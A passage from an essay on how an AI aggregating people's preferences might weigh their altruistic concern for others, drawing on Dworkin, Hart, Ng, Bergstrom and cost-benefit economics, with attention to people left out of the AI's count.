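| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 to person 2, 0.4 to person 3 | 0.7 | 0.7147 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 to person 1, 0.7 to person 3 | 0.4 | 0.2715 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 to person 1, 0.6 to person 4 | 1.5 | 0.6511 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 to person 3 | 1.4 | 2.3627 |

Everyone cares about person 3, who has the highest local weight. But person 3 keeps only a fifth of the influence they receive and passes most of it to person 4, who keeps four fifths of what they receive. Person 4 therefore ends up with more than half of the group's influence in the global model, though only person 3 cares about person 4 directly.

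This changes what the group does. The four people are choosing among options a, b and c, and each gets two points for their favorite, one for their second choice and none for their last. Option a wins if the AI adds private utilities, b wins in the local model and c wins in the global model. Option c is person 4's favorite and the last choice of persons 1 and 3.

All four people have standing in this example, but the same equations also give the weight of someone without it. The AI removes that person's starting unit and lets the others pass on their influence as before. If only person 4 lacks standing, their global weight falls from 2.36 to 1.44, still by far the largest of the four. If only person 2 lacks standing, their weight falls from 0.27 to 0.06, because their only carer, person 1, receives little influence to pass on. A person without standing therefore needs carers who are themselves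 well loved, and being a bit selfish also helps.

The global model can give weight to people whom no counted person has thought about. Suppose a counted parent gives 0.4 to an uncounted child, who would keep half of any influence and give the other half to an orphan. In the local model, the child has a weight of 0.4 and the orphan has none, while in the global model each has 0.2. As Bourlès and colleagues put it, people who care about others' total utilities end up caring about their friends' friends. Concern might also pass down a family line to people not yet born, though that raises its own difficulties.

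The child has lost half of the parent's concern by being kind to the orphan. In the global model, someone who keeps no share for themselves has a weight of zero, however many people love them and whether or not they have standing. In the local model, they would keep what others gave them. It seems perverse for an AI to neglect people because they are generous, although a truly selfless person wouldn't object.

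Selflessness can also leave the equations without a unique solution. If two people each care only about the other's total utility, their utilities must be equal but could take any value, such as 3 or 50. Salehi-Abari and colleagues prove that there is exactly one solution if no weight is negative, each person's weights sum to one, and everyone gives some weight to themselves. The earlier paper by Salehi-Abari and Boutilier points out that some people can be wholly selfless as long as the chain of concern from them eventually reaches someone who isn't. For example, a selfless mother causes no problem if her child wants something. But requiring weights that aren't negative excludes spite and envy, which Russell shows can cancel a good deal of kindness.

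### How often concern changes the decision

To find out how much this matters in larger groups, Salehi-Abari and colleagues simulated 1,000 people choosing among five options. The computer generated the social networks and ranked the options at random for each person. Each person kept a quarter of their unit and divided the rest equally among their neighbors.

When people's concern followed the global model, a system that added up only their private utilities chose the wrong option in about half of the runs. The average loss was 22 percent of the difference in total utility between the best and worst options. When concern followed the local model, ignoring it led to the wrong choice 58 percent of the time, with an average loss of 28 percent. Mistaking local concern for global, or the reverse, mattered much less. The two models disagreed in about 12 percent of runs, and the average loss was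 around 1 percent.

They also tried real rankings from the 2002 Irish general election, using 3,800 complete ballots from Dublin West. Leaving out concern still changed the winner in 22 to 46 percent of runs, depending on the model and how they scored the ballots. But the average loss, where they report it, was only 2 or 3 percent, so the wrong winner was usually nearly as good as the right one. They assigned the ballots to people in the network at random, whereas real friends often vote alike. If your friends already want what you want, counting your concern for them presumably changes less.

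The size of the effect depends on how selfish people are. Adding private utilities gave a different result from the global model in 59 percent of runs when everyone kept 5 percent of their unit, and in 29 percent of runs when everyone kept 75 percent.

The weight a person gets also depends on whether concern in the network is mutual. In one set of simulations, newer members cared about older ones, who might not care about them in return, as in some workplaces. The more one-sided the concern became, the greater the loss from ignoring global concern. In the most one-sided networks, the local model was no longer a good substitute for the global one, because influence kept moving up the hierarchy. An uncounted person whose only friends are at the bottom of such a hierarchy could expect very little weight from the global model, because those friends would have their own units to share but would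 receive none from the people above them.

Salehi-Abari and colleagues also simulated a system handing out scarce goods, where each person wanted only one kind. Serving people in order of weight until each good ran out gave the highest total. The scarcer the goods, the more ignoring concern reduced this total. This order puts the people whom others care about at the front of the queue. An uncounted orphan would get the good only if some was left after everyone else who wanted it had been served.

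### When concern feeds on itself

If two people care about each other's total utility, some of the concern that each sends out comes back. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, work out what happens when person 1 gives a weight of α₁ to their own private utility and the remaining 1 − α₁ to person 2's total utility, while person 2 does the same with α₂. Person 1's final weight on their own private utility is

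α₁ / (1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂))

Suppose both values are a half. Each person then ends up giving two thirds of the weight to themselves and one third to the other. They meant to divide their concern equally, but half of the weight each gave the other went to the other's concern for them.

Some decision theorists, including Bell and Keeney, would avoid this loop by letting people care only about each other's private utility. Simon and colleagues think using total utility better respects what the other person wants. They also show that the loop doesn't make two people's preferences identical, so even a very devoted couple can disagree about where to have dinner.

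The loop converges in this case because the weights sum to one, but it may not converge without that limit. In the economics puzzle *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other. Suppose each gets 3 points of private utility from a plate of spaghetti and cares about the other's total utility at a rate of 2. Then U = 3 + 2U for each of them, and the only solution is −3. If the plates are twice as good, the solution falls to −6, so an AI trying to raise their total utility would take away their spaghetti.

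*Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) describes other ways such systems can go wrong. If each person's utility is always one point more than the other's, there is no solution. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, there are two solutions, one with both people at 0 and one with both at 1. Ray and Vohra read this as two people in love who could be happy together or miserable together. The equations don't determine which, so an AI couldn't add up the utilities until someone chose between the two solutions.

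Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, uses the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to work out when a system like this gives everyone definite preferences over what each person gets. Roughly, a person's own utility must outweigh the feedback from everybody else's. Bergstrom extends the theory to an infinite series of people to cover future generations.

For the additive case, Bourlès and colleagues put each person's concern for every other person's total utility in a matrix, whose largest eigenvalue must be below 1. The eigenvalue measures how much concern grows or shrinks each time it passes from one person to the next. For two people, the product of their two rates must be below 1. Romeo could care about Juliet at a rate of 1.5, provided she cared about him at a rate below two thirds.

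Even below that limit, the loop can produce very large weights. Suppose the AI counts a couple and a loner, but not the couple's child. Each parent cares about the other's total utility at 0.9 and about the child at 0.5. The child cares only about itself. The loner cares about nobody else, and nobody else cares about the loner. If the AI solves the couple's equations and adds up the results, the parents and the child each get a weight of 10, and the loner gets 1.

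Those figures again depend on how each parent's utility is scaled. The AI could divide that utility by the weight on the parent's own private utility, so that this weight becomes 1, as Bourlès and colleagues do. Or it could give each parent one unit of influence.

| Scale | Each parent | Child | Loner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations as written | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Weight on own private utility set to 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
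| One unit of influence each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The parents would make the same choices in every row. Part of Bergstrom's paper is about which changes to a system of utilities leave people's preferences unchanged in this way. An AI could watch this family for years and still be unable to determine whether the child should count as much as ten loners or two thirds of one. An uncounted orphan whom nobody cared about would have a weight of zero on all three scales.

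## Does counting concern for others count some people twice?

Russell's machine gave Alice's well-being more weight than Bob's because Bob cared about Alice and she didn't care about him. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that such results are unfair, and that a fair count would leave out what people want for one another. If Dworkin is right, a fair count would leave people without standing with no influence, because they have influence only through what others want for them.

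### The law school and the swimming pool

Dworkin made the argument in The New York Review of Books in 1976, while discussing two men rejected by law schools. The University of Texas refused Sweatt in 1945 because he was black. The University of Washington later refused DeFunis, who was Jewish, but would have admitted him with the same record if he had belonged to a minority it favored. Dworkin wanted to show that a person could condemn Texas's decision without condemning Washington's.

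Texas could have defended its segregated law schools by adding up people's preferences. Dworkin thought it plausible that most preferences in postwar Texas favored segregated law schools, even after allowing for how strongly people felt. If adding up preferences is a fair way to decide, then excluding Sweatt was fair.

Dworkin answered by dividing preferences into two kinds. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, while an external preference is about what other people get. A white applicant might want segregation because it improves his own chances of a place, which is a personal preference. He might also want it because he has contempt for black people, which is an external preference. If only personal preferences count, Sweatt's chances depend on how much he and others want the same places. If external preferences count too, his chances also depend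 on the "respect or affection" others have for him.

On this view, counting people's affection for others distorts the result in the same way as counting their contempt. Dworkin imagines a town that can afford a swimming pool or a theater, but not both. Suppose 40 people want to swim and 50 want to see plays, all equally strongly, so the theater should win. Another 20 people never swim, but they admire athletes and want the swimmers to have their pool. If the town counts those 20, the pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin calls this "a form of double counting", because each swimmer benefits from their own preference and again from the preference of an admirer. The theater would still win if the playgoers had 20 admirers of their own, but Dworkin points out that the losing side may be unable or unwilling to develop feelings that restore the balance.

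So a designer who accepts the argument has to exclude both A's love for E and B's dislike. Most designers would gladly exclude the dislike but would find it harder to exclude the love. In the town choosing between a clinic and a road, excluding the love would mean that E doesn't get the clinic.

The two kinds of preference can also be hard to separate. In the same New York Review of Books essay, Dworkin considers a white student who wants white classmates. This preference looks personal because it concerns the student's own company, but it often depends on contempt for black people. Dworkin thought that where prejudice was widespread, no practical test could separate the two, and no appeal to total preferences could fairly justify a disadvantage to the group people despised. Preferences based on love can be just as hard to separate. If A wants a clinic partly so that E won't have to move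 away, that wish is partly for E's sake and partly so that A can keep E's company.

### Did anyone get two votes?

The best-known objection came from H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, whose essay *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) appears in Nino's anthology *Rights*. Hart says that real double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. By that standard, nobody is double counted in the town with the pool, where the swimmer's preference and the admiring neighbor's each count once. Ignoring the neighbor's preference because it is about somebody else would be "undercounting" the neighbor. Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) quotes the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker, who made much the same complaint in 1978 and called the problem "half counting".

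Hart gives a real case in which people's disinterested preferences may have done some good. He suggests that when England legalized sexual relationships between men in 1967, liberal heterosexuals, who had nothing to gain for themselves, may have tipped the balance. He doesn't see how their opponents could complain that the procedure had treated anyone unequally.

Hart also doesn't think that losing to other people's external preferences is necessarily an insult. It may mean only that the losers are too few and should try to change some minds. This seems right for a voter in a working democracy, but it doesn't apply to a person without standing. E wasn't one of the people the AI counted, so nobody can tell E that everyone counted for one. If E is an infant or hasn't been born, E can't change minds either.

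Replying to Hart in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin grants that Hart would have a point if the town were counting votes. Someone who votes for Sarah's success has no vote left for their own, and would have reason to feel cheated if officials then discarded the one they cast. But a person who reports an extra preference to a "utilitarian computer" doesn't weaken the others they have reported. Their preferences for themselves count as much as those of someone who is indifferent to Sarah, and their preference for her success counts as well.

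Whether Dworkin or Hart is right again seems to depend on how utilities are scaled, though neither was thinking about scaling them for a machine. If A loses no influence by caring about E, Dworkin's complaint applies. If E's share has to come out of A's single unit, A's preferences are much more like votes, and Hart's complaint about undercounting is a good one.

Dworkin didn't think his argument depended much on the phrase "double counting". He wrote that the phrase was "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it".

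### Sarah and the Nazi

Dworkin's argument begins with a constitution that nobody would accept, under which Sarah's preferences count twice as much as anyone else's. He then imagines a constitution that treats everyone alike, in a community where a surprising number of people love Sarah and want her preferences to count double. They are unhappy whenever she gets only an ordinary share. If the government counts their unhappiness, Sarah will get much more than she otherwise would, and the neutral constitution will become much like the one everybody rejected.

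The obvious utilitarian answer is that the government is only noting that many people are disappointed, as it would note any other fact, without agreeing that Sarah deserves extra.

Dworkin shows why this fails with the example of a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied and Jews to have fewer, because of who they are. Preferences are supposed to be added up because everyone's deserve to be weighed on the same scales. Anyone who believes that must also believe that the Nazi is wrong about justice. An official can be neutral between people who like poetry and people who like push-pin, an old children's game, because nothing in this theory of justice favors either, but can't be neutral between the theory and its denial. If the Nazi's preference is counted, the official has a duty to satisfy the Nazi's view as well as a duty to defeat it.

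It isn't clear that this is a contradiction. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) suggests that if the Nazi's preference won the count, it would win because enough people wanted that outcome. That isn't the Nazi's own reason, so an official who counted the preference would not be conceding that the Nazi's theory is true. Chang also thinks that a utilitarian could campaign against Nazis and still consistently count their preferences.

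Chang objects that such a utilitarian becomes a "political pollster", who harms people to satisfy a theory he believes is false, because it is popular. I trust this weaker charge more than Dworkin's stronger one, since a consistent procedure can still be one that nobody should build.

Dworkin allows one way of counting political preferences without contradiction. A "thin" theory that covers only how a community should choose its constitution could give the Nazi's choice the same weight as anyone else's. CEV looks somewhat like such a theory, because the people in the extrapolation base decide what process should come next. If 80 percent of humanity chose to disenfranchise the other 20 percent, as Yudkowsky feared, an AI could carry out the decision without contradicting itself, so consistency alone would not protect the 20 percent.

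### Affection without a theory

Unlike the Nazi, who has a view about who deserves what, A simply loves E. Dworkin insists that the preferences of the people who love Sarah are out of place even if they come from "special affection" rather than political theory, but his argument seems weakest here. Chang objects that people who sympathize more with some than with others aren't asserting a rival theory, so their feelings can't contradict utilitarianism. Chang gives the example of a white man who takes some pleasure in the success of black people and more in the success of other whites.

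Chang would still exclude such feelings, including A's love for E, but for a different reason. Adding up preferences is meant to give equal weight to equal interests, and an impartial observer committed to that would keep nepotism and tribalism out of public policy, whether the partiality comes from a doctrine or from personal feeling. This argument doesn't need the claim about contradiction.

In another respect Chang excludes less than Dworkin, who would also discount a preference about one's own life if it rests on a moral view, such as an ascetic's wish to have less so that others can have more. Chang points out that if environmentalists enjoy recycling because they think it right, a planner following Dworkin's rule would have to ignore their satisfaction, count the hours they spend, and look for ways to make them recycle less. Chang's modified rule counts people's moral views where those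 views shape their own lives, and ignores them where they concern what others should do or get. So A could spend A's own money on E without the planner treating it as a mistake, but A's wish that the town build E a clinic would not count.

### How far economists would go

John Harsanyi, whose theorem designers often use to justify adding up utilities, at first excluded only sadism, envy, resentment and malice. His work published in 1977 and 1982 kept the extra weight that people give to their families and friends. Chang reports that by *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988), Harsanyi had adopted Dworkin's position and wanted to exclude all external preferences. A person with standing and one friend who cares at 0.8 has a weight of 1.8 under the earlier rule and 1 under the later one.

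Harsanyi still believed that people really care about one another. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he argued that parents who make sacrifices for their children are mainly trying to make the children happy, and that any pleasure the parents get from it is secondary. He thought it absurd that all kindness could be a way of pursuing one's own happiness.

Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, uses a small example to show what happens when the sum includes such kindness. Person 1 cares only about their own welfare. Person 2 cares about both her own welfare and person 1's, but gives person 1's welfare half as much weight as her own. Society must choose between x and y.

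| | Person 1's welfare | Person 2's welfare | Total welfare | Total with person 2's concern added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

Total welfare is higher in x, but y has the higher sum once person 2's concern for person 1 is included, because person 1's welfare then counts 1.5 times. Counting her concern therefore selects the outcome she likes less, since even with that concern included, x is worth 8 to her and y only 5. Russell was willing to let Bob end up with less than Alice because Bob would be content with the result, but that defense isn't available here.

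Ng compares this with laws on parental neglect, which should make a child's welfare count as much as the parents'. Making it count for more would be a second mistake.

However, Ng does count some of what people feel about one another. If A is happier when E does well, that happiness is part of A's own welfare, so it counts. Ng calls this "minding". Ng leaves out "concerning", where A would choose what is better for E even if that made A less happy. To show the difference, Ng imagines that one of two people must die. They are alike except that one has no close friends and the other has many relatives who would grieve. Most people would hope that the second survives, and Ng thinks they are right, because the relatives' grief is real suffering that hasn't already been counted.

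Suppose 0.3 of A's 0.8 is minding and the other 0.5 is concerning. If the AI counts only the minding, A's total for the clinic is 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5. Adding B's 2 gives 7, so the road wins with 9. E would lose the clinic because most of A's love is the unselfish kind, which the AI doesn't count.

A machine could also satisfy A's concern for E without helping E. A's happiness depends on what A believes about E, so building the road and telling A that E was in excellent health might do nearly as well. Ng deliberately sets aside such side effects. Harsanyi gives the general reason to worry about them, which is that people don't want to live in a fool's paradise. Someone who loves E wants E to be well, and a convincing report doesn't fulfill that wish if E is not.

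There is an important condition in Ng's argument, though. Ng leaves out pure concern for others when their welfare is "already fully concerned for in the social welfare function", that is, when the total already includes them. E's welfare isn't in the total at all. By Ng's own reasoning, then, A's other 0.5 should go back in, and E gets the clinic. (Economists have a version of this dispute about cost-benefit analysis, where the conditions for adding altruistic values matter just as much.)

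### Giving your weight away

In *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* (1998), the philosopher David Sobel takes a view closer to Hart's. He thinks people should be able to decide for themselves where the moral weight they are due goes. If a father would rather his share went to his daughter's cause than to his own welfare, promoting his welfare anyway is no favor to him.

This fits the rule that gives everyone one unit of influence, because any influence the father passes to his daughter comes out of his own share. This is not double counting in any sense Hart would recognize, and Dworkin's own remark about votes suggests he might have had to agree.

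But Sarah's case is still a problem. If 100 people each pass her half a unit, she has a weight of 51, while someone whom nobody loves has a weight of 1. Nobody has voted twice, but her chances still depend on being loved. Dworkin's phrase mixes two complaints, one that some people get more than their share of influence and another that some people's fate depends on their popularity. Giving each person a fixed share resolves the first complaint but not the second.

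Sobel's proposal also assumes that a person has some weight to direct, and E has none. A can give E part of A's weight, but if A prefers to keep it, then under Sobel's principle E has no ground for complaint, because the weight was A's.

### Standing and the filter together

Dworkin and his critics mostly argue about communities in which everyone counts. A designer must decide separately who has standing and whether to count their feelings for others, so four combinations are possible.

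Suppose G moves to the town. Nobody loves G, and B dislikes G enough to lose half a point for every point G gains. A still cares about E at 0.8, and neither E nor G has feelings about anyone else. If the AI adds up utilities without limiting each person to one unit, the weights are as follows.

| Who has standing | Feelings about others | E's weight | G's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Ignored | 1 | 1 |
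| Everyone | Counted | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Only A and B | Counted | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Only A and B | Ignored | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the town's nurse has one free appointment, worth 3 points to E and 5 to G. If everyone has standing and the AI ignores their feelings about others, G gets the appointment by 5 to 3. This is the arrangement Dworkin wanted. E no longer benefits from A's love but would still get the clinic.

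If everyone has standing and the AI counts their feelings, the appointment is worth 5.4 for E and 2.5 for G, so E gets it even though G needs it more. Harsanyi's earlier rule, which removes only the hostile feelings, would raise G's figure to 5, but G would still lose because somebody loves E.

If only A and B have standing and the AI counts their feelings, E gets the appointment, because treating E adds 2.4 to the total and treating G lowers it by 2.5. If G were the only patient, the AI would leave the appointment empty. Without B's dislike, treating G would leave the total unchanged, so the AI would have no reason to prefer either option.

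The AI counts E's interest at less than its full value and G's at less than zero, so it would be wrong to call this double counting. But the complaint behind that phrase is now at its strongest, because E's chances depend entirely on other people's affection, which could only add to them when E had standing.

*Utility and Rights* (Frey 1984) describes a similar worry about the utilitarian explanation of why killing is wrong. If killing is wrong because of its effects on other people, such as grief and fear, then the protection disappears whenever those effects do. Utilitarians can also count the future happiness the victim loses, but an AI that gives E no standing can't count E's loss.

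The last arrangement gives standing only to A and B and ignores their feelings about others. E and G both have a weight of zero, and the town builds the road. E and G are equal to each other, but Hart shows that such equality can be worth little. A tyrant who has banned one religion doesn't improve matters by banning them all, even though the ban then applies to everyone equally.

The filter helps G, who is better off ignored than hated. But a designer could help G just as much by removing only the hostile feelings, which would leave E with 0.8. Removing the kind feelings too leaves E with nothing and doesn't help G any further.

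The difference is larger still when people care a little about everybody. If everyone has standing, ignoring that concern changes no decisions, because everyone's weight falls by the same amount, to 1. But ignoring it can be disastrous for people who lack standing. In the earlier example of 1,000 slightly caring people, an uncounted person's weight would fall from 91 percent of a counted person's to zero.

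A designer might follow Ng's condition and count people's concern only for those without standing. A's feelings about B would then be excluded, while A's love for E would still count. This avoids double counting, but if three people each cared about E at 0.8, E would have a weight of 2.4, more than twice that of anyone with standing. The designer could cap E's weight at 1, but G would still have no weight. Guaranteeing G a minimum weight that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings would fix this, but it would also give G standing.

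Dworkin accepts that people may act on their concern for others. He says that a democracy may vote for foreign aid or for conservation on behalf of later generations, and that the hope for justice may depend on people voting in that spirit. But he denies that people's wanting a policy is itself the reason it is right. He thinks the case for the English reform of 1967 would have been just as strong if hardly any heterosexuals had supported it.

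By the same reasoning, what a town owes E can't depend on how much A cares about E. But if an AI only adds up preferences and leaves E's out, it can take account of what it owes E only through A's concern. Dworkin's filter removes that concern, so it is safe only when everyone the decision affects has standing. A designer who took the filter from Dworkin and the list of people from CEV would have a respectable argument for each choice, but together they would make everyone left off the list count for nothing.

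## When do economists add altruistic values to a total?

Economists who evaluate public projects often leave out people's concern for one another, much as Dworkin wanted, but for a different reason. They worry that counting it can lead them to approve projects that make everyone worse off.

Bergstrom shows how this can happen with a couple, Alice and Bob, who could rent a larger apartment. Alice would get a study and Bob a lounge, and each would pay $100 a month for their own room. Neither would use the other's room, but they are fond of each other, so each would also pay $50 a month for the other to have theirs. The larger apartment costs an extra $250 a month. Their private values total $200, which is too little, but adding their altruistic values brings the total to $300, which is enough.

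Suppose they take the apartment and split the extra rent. Alice pays $125 for a study worth $100 to her, so she loses $25. Bob also loses $25, and because Alice cares half as much about his money as about her own, his loss costs her another $12.50. The same is true for Bob, so each is $37.50 worse off. The $300 included the value each places on the other having a room but left out their concern about the rent the other would pay.

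If an analyst asks Alice and Bob what they would pay for the apartment, each will say $150, and the analyst will recommend it at any extra rent up to $300. Bergstrom suggests asking what each would pay if they split the cost equally. Each would then also consider the other's rent and answer $100. Asking what each would pay for their own room, ignoring the other person, is simpler and gives the same answer.

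Bergstrom made the same point about public safety in 1982, as Brady (2008) recounts in *The Value of Human Life*. If the benefits to Peter include his pleasure at Paul's safety, the costs to Peter must include "Peter's regrets for Paul's reduced consumption" after Paul pays the tax.

*Altruism in cost-benefit analysis* (Johansson, 1992) describes the usual argument for ignoring altruism as one about double counting. Dworkin also used that phrase, but the economists' objection is narrower. Alice and Bob could count their altruism and still decide correctly if they applied it to both the rent and the rooms, which would make the benefits $300 and the costs $375.

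### Why private values are usually enough

Bergstrom proves that under pure altruism, where each person's total utility is U_i(v_1, …, v_n) as defined earlier, a project whose private values add up to more than it costs is what economists call a potential Pareto improvement. This means that some way of dividing the cost would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The town can charge each person a little less than the project is worth to them and still cover the cost, so everyone's private utility rises. Pure altruists never mind other people's gains, so everyone's total utility rises too.

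The private test is sufficient but not necessary, since some projects that fail it would still make everyone happier. Suppose a rich aunt values each extra dollar for her poor nephew at $1.50. A project would cost her $10 and be worth $8 to him, so it fails the private test. But his $8 gain is worth $12 to her, so they both want the project.

This is a weak argument for the project, because both of them would do better if she gave him the $10. Bergstrom points out that when transferring money could benefit everyone, even a slightly wasteful project can count as a potential improvement. He therefore looks at situations where no transfer could help one person without making another worse off. Even then, a large project can fail the private test and still benefit everyone. But under fairly mild assumptions, everyone can gain from more of a public good only if the first small increase doesn't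 fail the test. If the first acre of a park costs more than people would privately pay for it, no larger park can benefit all of them, however much they care about one another.

### When people care about safety but not money

In the apartment example, Alice cares about Bob's rent as much as she cares about his lounge. By contrast, *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety* (Jones-Lee, 1991) considers someone who cares about other people's safety but is indifferent to everything else in their lives. The full altruistic value belongs in the total only if everyone's concern is of this kind. Peter is then glad that Paul is safer and doesn't mind Paul's taxes, so no loss offsets Peter's gain.

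The apartment can show what happens in between. Let α be how much each of them cares about a dollar's worth of benefit to the other, and β how much each cares about a dollar that the other pays. Each gains 100(1 + α) from the two rooms, and if the extra rent is p, each loses (p/2)(1 + β). The highest extra rent at which they should take the apartment is therefore

p = 200 × (1 + α)/(1 + β)

| What each cares about | α | β | Highest extra rent |
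|---|---|---|---|
| The other's room and money equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | $200 |
| The other's money, but less than their room | 0.5 | 0.25 | $240 |
| Only the other's room | 0.5 | 0 | $300 |
| Only the other's money | 0 | 0.5 | $133 |

If each cares only about the other's room, the naive analyst's $300 is correct, and they should take the apartment at $250. If each cares only about the other's money, even the private total of $200 is too high. Similarly, Long argues in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life* that conventional analysis undervalues lives if people care mainly about others' safety and overvalues them if they care mainly about others' wealth.

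Disagreeing with Bob about what is good for him isn't enough reason to add altruistic values to the total. Andersson and Lindberg note that Jones-Lee reached the same conclusion as Bergstrom for people whose concern is purely paternalistic. The exception is people who care only about the other person's safety, because they ignore what that person has to give up for it.

American agencies use private values when they decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. Brady cites a survey in which people said they would pay about $1,589 to cut their own risk of dying by five in ten thousand. Two thousand such people would together pay about $3.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so $3.2 million is the "value of a statistical life". Other estimates use the extra wages people earn for dangerous work. Elephant handlers at the Philadelphia Zoo, for example, earned an extra $1,000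 a year. That extra pay reflects how the handlers value their own safety, but not what their friends would pay to keep them safe.

Brady thinks people's concern for others is mostly concern for their safety, and wants agencies to raise the value they place on a statistical life. Whether he is right about that concern depends on evidence about how paternalistic people are. *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life* (Jones-Lee, 1992) extended the theory to more kinds of concern, and Brady takes from it an estimate that altruism should add 10 to 40 percent. That would raise the Environmental Protection Agency's figure from $6.1 million to between $6.7 million and $8.5 million.

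### How much difference it makes

In the Greensboro survey, people would pay about five times as much to protect all of North Carolina as to protect themselves, which suggests that altruistic values could be much larger than that. An agency should ignore the extra amount if their concern is pure altruism, but count all of it if they care only about others' safety.

For *Altruistic and private valuations of risk reduction*, Viscusi, Magat and Forrest (1987) surveyed 785 consumers about insecticide injuries. For one pair of injuries, consumers would pay an average of $2,080 for each pair prevented in their own household and $5.01 for every thousand pairs prevented in the rest of the state, or about half a cent per pair. At that rate, a million households would together pay $5,010 to prevent one pair, more than twice what the affected household would pay for itself.

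Other surveys have found no altruism at all. Brady describes a review of 96 estimates in which people would pay more to reduce a risk for themselves than to reduce it for everybody, themselves included. Brady sensibly blames the surveys for this result, which taken literally would mean that people want others to be in danger. Some of the surveys didn't make it clear that the public program would protect the respondent too. People may also have given low answers in the hope that others would pay.

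Jorge Araña and Carmelo León tried to avoid these problems when they surveyed 700 households about influenza. They asked one group what they would pay for a vaccine and the other what they would pay for a public program that reduced the risk by the same amount. The amounts for the public program were 14 to 24 percent higher. That is far less than five times as much, though the two surveys covered different risks and asked different questions. Basing a safety budget on either multiple would be unwise without knowing why people gave their answers.

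### The argument over surveys

Contingent valuation surveys ask people what they would pay for something they can't buy in a market. Banzhaf (2016), in *Constructing Markets*, traces the first application to Robert Davis, who interviewed visitors to the Maine woods for his 1963 dissertation. Davis asked whether they would still have come if the trip had cost more, and varied the amount until their answer changed. Economists later used surveys to value wilderness that respondents would never visit, for which there was no behavior to observe. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, Exxon funded a large literature criticizing the method.

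During this dispute, Milgrom argued in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993) that economists should add up only private values. As Brady explains the position, someone who respects other people's own preferences should be willing to pay the same amount for public safety as a selfish person. Bergstrom reports that several environmental economists at the conference found it hard to accept that studies should ignore altruistic values.

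Michael Hanemann objected that altruism is as legitimate a reason as any other for valuing something. Carson and Hanemann take the same approach in their handbook chapter, *Contingent Valuation*, where a person's reason for caring about a park does not affect the basic theory. If you want to preserve a national park for your grandchildren, both their well-being and the park itself are part of your utility.

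Hanemann is right that love is a good reason to pay for something, but Alice and Bob's problem is that the analyst mistakenly asked about only half of what they cared about. Hanemann's objection is stronger for the grandchildren. If they are too young to answer the survey or pay for the park, their own value is missing from the total and they have no tax bill for their grandparents to regret.

Answers also depend on what people think they are paying for. Bergstrom considers a survey question about how much a household would pay to increase the whooping crane population by ten percent. Respondents might state the amount they would pay if the increase depended on them alone, or the largest tax increase they would accept for themselves and people like them. Bergstrom wants the tax figure, and expects strong altruists to state a much larger one if they think the increase depends only on them.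 When researchers went back to people who had said they would pay to restore animal populations, about 40 percent said they had wanted to do their fair share.

Johansson's remedy is to tell respondents that everyone else will pay exactly what the project is worth to them. Johansson and Kriström (2021), in *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments*, prove that this works for pure altruists. If Bob pays $100 for a lounge worth $100 to him, he is no better or worse off. Alice then has no reason to raise or lower her answer for his sake, so she gives her private value of $100 for the study.

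This remedy is harder to use when a survey asks people to accept or reject a fixed price that everyone would pay. Johansson and Kriström give an example with two people who each have a disposable income of 20,000. One is selfish and would pay up to 394 for an environmental improvement. The other is an altruist whose private value is only 198, but who would accept any price up to 264 because at that price the selfish person is getting a bargain. If the selfish person cares more about money, and so would pay less for the improvement, the altruist's limit drops to 159, even though the altruist's private value is still 198.

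An open-ended question about the most someone would pay avoids this problem, but respondents may exaggerate or understate their answers to influence the decision. Johansson and Kriström call this a catch-22. They suggest asking one group only about private values and another about everything they would pay for, and using questions about motives to identify the pure altruists.

### Not knowing who you are

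Another proposal is to ask people what they would want behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know their place in society. In *Citizen Preferences and BCA*, Beeson, Chilton and colleagues have each person imagine an equal chance of being anyone in the group, an idea they take from Harsanyi. The person knows what benefits and taxes come with each position.

Beeson and colleagues work through an example with three people. Alice has an income of £2,000, Bob £3,000 and Chioma £5,000, and each gives the others' benefits and money a weight of 0.2. A project is worth £300 to Alice, £200 to Bob and £100 to Chioma. It costs £600, which they pay in proportion to their incomes.

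If the three know who they are and count their concern for each other's benefits and taxes, their values add up to only £558, so the project fails. If Alice and Chioma swap benefits, the total rises to £602. The total changes because the method multiplies the most each person would want the group to spend by that person's share of the tax. Chioma pays half of the tax, so her opinion counts most. This principle is known as "one pound, one vote". Behind the veil, each person's opinion counts equally, and the total is £600 in both cases.

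In this example, altruism behind the veil gives the same total as private values alone, which fits Bergstrom's result. If the three people put a weight of 0.2 on one another's benefits but none on one another's taxes, the same formula would give £840. The model assumes that an extra pound is worth the same to rich and poor. Its test of whether the winners could compensate the losers also assumes that everyone has the same feelings about the people in each position.

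The veil covers only the positions the analyst has listed, so if E isn't on the list, nobody has to imagine being E. The analyst could add a position for someone with no income who pays no tax. Everyone would then have a selfish reason to care about that person, but adding the position would give E standing.

### When the beneficiary isn't in the sum

Like Ng's rule, Bergstrom's depends on the beneficiary already being counted in the total. Alice's $50 for Bob's lounge doesn't need to be added because Bob's own $100 is included.

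Suppose a playground costs 80 and is worth 100 to a child. Her two parents wouldn't enjoy it themselves, but each values it at 30 for her sake. Whether the playground's total value exceeds its cost depends on whose values the analyst counts.

| Values counted | Total | Does the total cover the cost of 80? |
|---|---|---|
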